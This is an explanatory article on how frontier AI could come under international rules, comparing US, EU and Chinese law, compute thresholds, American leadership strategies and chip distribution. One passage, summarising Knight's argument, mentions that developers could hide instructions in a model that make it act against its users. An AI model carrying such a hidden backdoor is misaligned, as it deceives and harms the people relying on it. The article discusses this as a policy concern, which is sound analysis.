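# International AI regulation: whether the United States should lead or must act with China and the European Union

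## Frontier AI rules in the United States, China and the European Union

International regulation of frontier AI means rules, shared by more than one country, for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can train such models. In 2025 governments, researchers and AI companies disagreed about how shared rules could come about. Some held that the United States should set the rules first and that other countries would then copy them, accept them or give in to pressure. In this section, a "US lead" means this sequence, not an American lead in the technology. Others held that no rule would work unless it bound the United States, China and the European Union, whether or not other countries joined. This section calls that a "three-party arrangement".

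The dispute sharpened in 2025 because the three powers moved apart. On 20 January President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the main federal instrument on frontier AI. In the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model with a reported training cost of only $6 million, which cast doubt on the assumption that American companies alone would lead AI development. The full set of experiments behind R1 probably cost far more. The European Union's duties on model developers began to apply in August. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an American administration determined to beat China in an AI race, and international meetings that had turned from safety to investment and adoption.

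### Training compute and compute thresholds

A rule for frontier AI needs a test for which models it covers, and legislators have mostly chosen one based on training compute. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, using a very large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Engineers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second, a measure of chip speed, but the legal thresholds refer to the total.

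For the usual kind of language model a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This version has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

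A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model falls under a rule. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for the heaviest duties at 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and required companies training models above it to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds.

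The number of models between the two thresholds is harder to establish. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, a law with the higher threshold would cover only OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, read a very similar test in a federal draft as also covering Anthropic, Google and Meta. His reading seems safer, because developers seldom publish their training compute and a list of outside estimates is likely to miss some models.

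Compute is also only a proxy for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an early frontier AI bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The EU addresses this problem by letting the Commission place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the top tier if it judges the risk high enough. California's legislators considered a similar power for their next bill, subject to the legislature's consent, but dropped the idea.

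### Laws, commitments, standards and treaties

A law, such as the EU AI Act, binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can punish breaches. A voluntary commitment is a promise with no penalty for breaking it, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A technical standard is a specification from a standards body that companies may ignore unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, and they must then bring their own law into line.

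The line between voluntary commitments and binding rules is less firm than their definitions suggest. In *What's In A Name* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out that voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

The table compares the main domestic rules for frontier AI developers.

| | Who must act | Main duties | Penalty |
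|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties from 10^25 FLOP or on designation | Documentation and copyright policy; in the top tier also model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US states | Large frontier developers; in California and New York, those with a model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue of $500 million or more | Published safety framework, risk assessment, incident reports; in Illinois also outside evaluation | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
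| US federal government | The six companies that signed the White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |
| China | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, registration, labels on generated content | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service; fines under cybersecurity and data laws |

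### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They apply to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. For models trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP, the company must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

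The Act states these duties in broad terms. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding, and a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

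That chapter requires a written safety framework and sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It also requires outside evaluation, unless a company's model resembles one already accepted as safe or the company cannot find a qualified expert. Even this weakened requirement was disputed, according to CSIS. Industry complained that the Code went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not evaluate themselves.

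Since 2 August 2026, a year after these duties took effect, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach them. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, require a company to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, order the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Union therefore has a single regulator that can remove a frontier model from a market of some 450 million people. Neither the White House nor the American states have an equivalent power over frontier models.

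### The United States

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI as of early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted hundreds of AI bills in Congress since 2017, of which fewer than thirty had been enacted by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were clauses in spending or defence legislation, and none gave an agency broad authority over AI.

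State legislatures have passed their own laws. S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. Its successors are much milder. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within fifteen days (24 hours where lives are in imminent danger) and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours, not fifteen days, and does not include whistleblower protections. Illinois's S.B. 315, approved in 2026, goes further than either in requiring third-party evaluation, which California and New York had both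 considered but dropped under opposition. All three laws aim at very large harms, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the European Code also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

The federal government responded by trying to block state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also called for national legislation to override state laws that "stifle innovation", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

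This policy became more complicated in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House began to consider compulsory review before release, but its order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not require such review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order has the director of the National Security Agency determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used an export control directive to block access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, for people who are not US citizens. Export controls are national rules that forbid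 supply abroad or require a licence for it, and they bind companies even without a frontier AI statute.

Congress came closest to a statute that same month, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. The draft would have adopted much of what the states require and enforced it strongly. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists audits every six months by licensed independent auditors with full access to company records and systems, and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how developers build models. Federal agencies would also have formed coalitions with "like-minded governments" to promote American standards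 abroad. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the draft summary expressly excluded China.

Trade unions and consumer groups attacked the draft's preemption clause. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that the draft had been split into eleven bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety rules went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Any federal law passed in 2027 may therefore be stricter than the June draft, but a president hostile to AI regulation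 would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

What the federal government had at the end of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI). Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

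1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company repairs the faults.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December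 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The compulsory audits in the June draft would have covered similar matters, with licensed auditors and daily fines.

### China

CSIS compared six American state bills, the European Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and found an "emerging global baseline" of four measures: having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. The comparison included no Chinese rules, so the baseline is really transatlantic, and Chinese law takes a different approach.

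The Congressional Research Service calls China's approach vertical because each rule addresses a particular technology, whereas the EU's horizontal AI Act covers all AI by level of risk. China's central text is a set of interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. A service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures do not cover a company that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house.

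The assessment is mostly about content. It is based on the basic requirements for generative AI services that TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in 2024. Politically forbidden material is first on their list of risks. Among other tests, a developer must give the model a sample of questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Since 1 September 2025, services must also label generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for the labels.

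Another TC260 document, the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, revised in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks. It lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI, much as the American and European texts do. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added AI risk monitoring to national legislation in general terms, without a compute threshold. Of the three, China has the firmest control over whether a chatbot may reach the public, but its measures on the dangers that frontier AI rules elsewhere address are mainly advisory.

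### International texts by early 2025

Three sets of texts already crossed borders when the dispute of 2025 began.

- **The Bletchley Declaration (November 2023).** At a summit in Britain 28 countries, among them the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate on understanding the risk. The declaration binds no one to do anything.
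- **The Seoul texts (May 2024).** Governments again issued statements without legal force, and China did not join them. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came from companies, eventually twenty, including China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, to say what level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. No one can enforce these promises. One outside tracker that CSIS cites gave Anthropic a B– for keeping them and the other leading developers C or worse.
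- **The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (opened for signature in September 2024).** The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention is a real treaty: states that ratify must ensure that public bodies, and private companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies each state may choose its own means of addressing the risks. National defence is outside its scope, and it has no rule specific to frontier models. The United States and the European Union signed in 2024; China did not. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, and in early 2025 it had none.

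## What it means for the United States to lead

People who want the United States to lead on AI may mean any of four things. American companies could build the best models. Congress could pass the first AI law, which other countries would then copy. Washington could make access conditional by opening its market or selling inputs such as advanced chips only to those who accept a rule. Or it could convene a group of allies. Only a copied law or conditional access would carry an American rule abroad, so the United States needs at least one of them to lead. Good models and willing allies may help, but a country can have both without having a rule to spread.

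### Having one without the others

In 2020 the United States led in AI models but not in legislation, chip controls or diplomacy. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, the strongest language model of its day. The United States had no AI statute for other countries to copy, and it did not restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022. It helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of mostly democratic governments, but France and Canada had convened the group.

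Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. West Germany and France had their own by 1978, although Sweden had no dominant computer industry and its market was too small to put pressure on them. The European Union has the best claim to have legislated first on AI. The Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) calls the EU's AI Act the world's first comprehensive AI law. The Act is a less pure example of leading by legislating first than Sweden's law, because it also makes access to the European market conditional on compliance.

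Conditional access requires control over something that others need, which need not be a frontier model. The only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, is in the Netherlands. In 2024 China refined 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in Al Bayan's *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة*, an Emirati commentary on technology supply chains. The Dutch government could in principle refuse export licences to any country that rejected a safety rule, even though no Dutch company trains models that rival the American ones. It has not tried this, and its existing limits on sales to China rest on security grounds and followed American pressure.

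Convening takes the fewest resources. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that produced the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual United Nations meeting open to every country, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Costa Rica has no frontier developer, no AI law that others have copied and no control over the supply of chips. A country convening a smaller group of allies likewise needs little beyond their trust.

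### The US government's position

Vice President JD Vance gave the Trump administration's first major speech on AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He made two promises about having the best models: the administration would keep American AI "the gold standard worldwide" and ensure that "the most powerful AI systems are built in the U.S.", as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025).

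Vance was open to some international rules. He asked for "international regulatory regimes that foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", according to *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that he had suggested rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on X, Elon Musk's social media platform. Conditional access relies on similar pressure, but here the condition was that Europe should regulate less.

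The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain. More than sixty countries, including China, signed it and pledged to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", to narrow digital divides and to make the technology sustainable. The declaration was not binding, so signing it would have placed no legal duty on American companies. The administration did not propose a text of its own for others to sign.

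Some American supporters nevertheless saw the speech as leadership on regulation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, took it as an invitation to Europe to abandon precautionary rules. It argues that layers of regulation weaken Western companies and leave the market to autocratic governments. The position is coherent, since one country can copy another's decision not to regulate. But those who hope for a US lead on frontier AI want other countries to copy duties on developers, and Vance proposed none.

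America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, has a chapter on leading in "international AI diplomacy and security". The law firm Davis Polk counts about sixteen policy actions in it. Some promote exports. The United States must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world", as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, and the Commerce Department is to help assemble export packages ranging from chips to applications. The plan also calls for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and for allies to adopt them too. If allies sell what the United States withholds, it proposes secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

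This is conditional access, and the plan allows for pressure even on friendly governments. But the rule they would have to accept is the export control itself, which governs who may buy the hardware without specifying how anyone must test or restrain a model. The chapter comes closest to safety where it calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, and for federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences. Both are domestic measures, and the plan does not make access to American technology depend on either.

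The plan criticised many international bodies for favouring "burdensome regulations" and being open to Chinese influence, which it proposed to counter. The United States could have done so by taking the lead in those bodies, but Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day before the Global Dialogue opened, that it would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" (Axios, 2025). He called the concern with existential risk an "ideological fixation".

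CSIS found the United States alone in opposing the Dialogue, and read the speech as sceptical even of voluntary compacts. The General Assembly had adopted the Dialogue by consensus a month before the speech. The speech also broke with earlier American practice, including that of President Trump's first term. The United States endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019, and led the drafting of a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, but by September 2025 it had stopped bringing countries together on AI rules.

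Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, repeated the rejection the following February. He argued instead that AI governance "must be local" and that the United States would win "on the merits" by helping other countries build on American technology. He offered development loans, export credit and a corps of technical volunteers, all without safety conditions. He also took credit for the repeal of the diffusion framework, a Biden-era rule that had sorted countries into tiers for AI exports and set security requirements for large chip purchases in the middle tier. The framework was the closest the United States had come to making chip sales conditional on the buyer following a rule about AI, although its requirements were mainly aimed at preventing theft and diversion.

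The administration has a theory of how good models lead to influence over rules. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards", according to the introduction to the government's *AI Action Plan* website. This is plausible for technical standards, because a ministry that buys American chips, models and software will probably adopt the formats and security practices that come with them. The theory is much weaker for frontier AI rules, which place duties on developers. India does not take on a duty to test models when it buys one from OpenAI, and the purchase does not change a Chinese developer's obligations.

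Exported AI models are built under the rules that bind their makers at home. Kratsios said that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. A strict American law would protect many of those users without any foreign government having to act. But Congress had passed no such law, and Kratsios wanted federal legislation on children, censorship, intellectual property and workers, and sector-by-sector regulation for everything else.

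In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign access to Fable and Mythos, which showed that Washington could withhold the best models as well as the chips. Within days the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme could easily include a safety condition, such as a duty to report serious incidents, but its reported purpose was only to decide which non-American users could have the models.

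President Trump restated the position on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good", though it had some bad elements that needed careful management. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported that the United States would therefore oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (super intelligence). The day before, Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Trump was about to talk to President Xi Jinping about a channel for AI incidents, so he evidently did not count every agreement with China as globalist.

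The Shenzhen statement supports none of the four meanings of leadership. Trump named no law for others to copy, no condition of access and no group that would write rules, and he did not rest his case on the quality of American models. He claimed something closer to a veto. Those models give the veto some force, and CSIS argued that global governance means little without the country that leads in the technology. From Paris to Shenzhen, the administration consistently pursued the best models and was willing to withhold technology from others. Neither policy amounts to leading on regulation, because the administration never tied either one to a rule on how developers must behave.

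### Knight's case for working with allies

Some critics of the administration shared its goal. In *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, Christina Knight (2025) agreed with much of Vance's speech, including his complaint about European rules, but argued in April 2025 that the United States could not stay ahead alone. Knight had moved to the AI company Scale AI after working as a senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

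Her argument begins with what would happen if Chinese models became the world's default. Chinese law requires models to follow the Communist Party's line and companies to give the state access to data it considers relevant to national security. Developers might also learn to hide instructions in a model that make it act against its users. These problems would spread with the models, much as Huawei equipment came to run in more than 70 per cent of 4G networks in sub-Saharan Africa.

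Knight then argues that better technology is not enough to prevent this. Countries may choose a cheaper model that is good enough, particularly if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. DeepSeek's R1 was open-weight, while most leading American models were not. Foreign regulation could also shut American companies out or raise their costs. She concludes that Washington should encourage open-weight releases and take part wherever others write the rules, including the drafting of the European Code of Practice, the International Organization for Standardization, the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD, the G7 and the G20.

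Staying out of such talks did not keep American companies out of reach of European rules. The Code went ahead regardless of Washington's view, and leading American developers signed it. The administration could argue that joining such talks lends them weight and that a country with the best models can ignore them, but the European example makes that argument harder to defend.

A more serious difficulty is that Knight wants the United States to shape other countries' rules before it has settled its own. She mostly treats regulation as a burden to lighten, though she also calls for common terms and definitions of risk that fit democratic principles. A government with this approach can soften a European draft, but it would need a frontier rule of its own before it could get others to adopt one. Her article makes a good case for the United States as a convener in support of the best models and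 their adoption, but only a weak one for US leadership on regulation.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious plan for allies, which he called an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

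The coalition would then use this advantage to achieve military superiority with AI and to bargain with other countries, offering a growing number of them a share of the technology's benefits in return for their support. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer and giving up the competition.

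The proposal arranges the best models, conditional access and a group of allies in a sequence. It also includes China at the end, which Knight's article does not. But access in the essay depends on support for the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. The terms don't include a common rule for testing or limiting frontier models, though a coalition that strong could presumably add one.

The strategy works only if the coalition stays far enough ahead, for long enough, that its rivals would rather settle than try to catch up. Until they settle, the coalition has a strong reason to move fast, so any limits on its own models would have to wait or would reduce its lead. A rival that understands the plan also knows that it will face worse terms later, and may race harder as a result. Amodei responds that autocracies might otherwise get powerful AI first, which he considers the greater danger.

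DeepSeek released R1 three months after the essay appeared, and many people took this as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), arguing that R1's low cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in prices and that later systems would need millions of chips, which controls could still keep from China. If he was right, the first stage of his plan could still work after R1. The second stage also needs a rival that will accept the bargain, and R1's release gave no evidence about whether China would.

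### Pax Silica

The United States did convene a group of allies, but to secure supply chains. On 12 December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington with Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore and Israel. The declaration, which the Australian Department of Industry reproduces in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers minerals, energy, chip manufacturing, data centres, networks and frontier models. The signatories want fewer "excessive dependencies" and will cooperate to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands. They also promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but they set no safety condition for becoming a trusted partner.

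The group grew quickly. By its second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 member countries as well as the European Union and Taiwan, according to *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America. Bean supports the initiative but reports the common criticisms that it binds nobody, lacks focus, revolves around the United States and leaves out Canada and Mexico. He found few tangible results in its first months.

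At the same summit, 35 governments signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). One of its three priorities is "pro-innovation regulation", which makes it the best evidence that the administration can lead other countries on regulation at all. The statement commits signatories to support policies that encourage innovation and investment, but it places no duty on developers, and almost any government could sign it without changing a law. In The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said the statement's message was that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

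According to Brussels Report (2026), Helberg also presented Pax Silica as a way to shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Global Dialogue. The European Union still joined, while it was putting its AI Act into effect. It did so to secure chip supplies and coordinate better with allies, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Allies can evidently follow the United States on supply chains while keeping a very different view of regulation.

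On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on what they want to protect, as the full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) sets out:

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains that would give a hostile actor a real military, intelligence or economic advantage, or whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could endanger the signatories' security.
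- **Critical infrastructure** covers the ports, transport, energy, communications and digital systems on which those supply chains depend.

The declaration contains no safety rules, such as a compute threshold, a duty to test models or report incidents, or a limit on what developers may build or release. The closest it comes is the word "misuse" in its definition of sensitive technologies, but the signatories attach no obligation to it. One of the five working groups they proposed would deal with the security and resilience of AI and might eventually take up safety. Another would deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

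Pax Silica's members make most of the world's advanced chips and the machines that print them, so together they could refuse to supply any developer that would not accept a common safety rule. This would extend the group's purpose beyond secure supply and create the kind of conditional access that a US lead requires. It would need the participation of the Netherlands and Taiwan, neither of which signed in San Francisco, and the US government would need a rule of its own to propose.

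## Is a US lead enough?

A later administration, or this one under pressure, might decide to lead on frontier AI rules after all. The case that American rules would then be enough, without an agreement with China or the European Union, has five premises:

1. The companies and chips that matter are mostly under US jurisdiction or control.
2. A US rule therefore covers most frontier development.
3. Other countries will copy the rule, or the United States can press them into it.
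4. One government acts faster than many.
5. The United States would in fact adopt such a rule.

If all five hold, a US lead would bring frontier AI under common rules sooner than a three-party arrangement could.

Whether a US lead is enough depends on the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to make most frontier developers test their models, US jurisdiction is already nearly enough. If the purpose is to stop anyone from releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own, a single developer outside the rule can defeat it. A US lead is then enough only if the United States can get that developer's government to join.

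### American companies and chips

American law can apply to a training run if the developer is an American company, the data centre is in the United States, or the chips fall under US export controls. There is good evidence that most frontier development meets at least one of these conditions.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They counted a system if it used AI chips and, when it started up, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset and China had 15 per cent. The American total was 17 times that of the European Union.

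Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one newly discovered system can change the countries' shares. China's share seemed to reach about 40 per cent in early 2022, but they could not tell whether the rise was real or due to gaps in their data. They trust the 2025 shares more because they checked them against other sources. The US Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. A data centre's location also doesn't show who uses it, since companies rent computing power across borders.

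A different method gives a similar result. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* put 72 per cent of the computing power in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI also calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

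Smuggled chips do not change these proportions much. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as a unit of computing power, into China by the end of 2025. This was roughly a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, or about 9 per cent of the world total. At the top of Epoch's range, 1.6 million smuggled H100s, China's share would still be about 12 per cent.

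A small share may still be enough to compete. By the same estimates, China had about three times as much computing power as xAI, which trains frontier models. Many different companies own the Chinese chips, and the data centres are smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Divided ownership and smaller sites are obstacles to a very large training run, but a determined government could reduce them.

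American control over the chips is also less direct than control over the companies. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States controls the export of these chips through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. In December 2024, the Commerce Department extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods and placed new controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In practice, this power also depends on Taiwan's cooperation, which Washington has so far had.

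### How long a US rule covers every dangerous model

American companies had trained 18 of the 25 largest models on record by early 2025, so a US rule would cover most frontier development. But a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one overtakes it. A rule on American developers stops covering every model with a given dangerous ability once someone outside American jurisdiction builds one.

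Epoch AI estimated this delay in May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what models can do. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Four months is also a fair estimate of China's lag, because most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese and China's closed models were no stronger. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, slightly more than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus.

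Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has directly measured how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares China's GLM-5.2, released in June, with older Anthropic models. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also tested models on simulated attacks on computer networks. One of these, on a company network, had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

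In the institute's internal tests in 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The institute cautions that its results cover only hacking and that the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Other evidence suggests a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show. That would bring Epoch's estimate of four months closer to eight, though the post concedes that outside hosting services may make open models look worse than they are. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the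 leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. A range of four to ten months fits most of these results.

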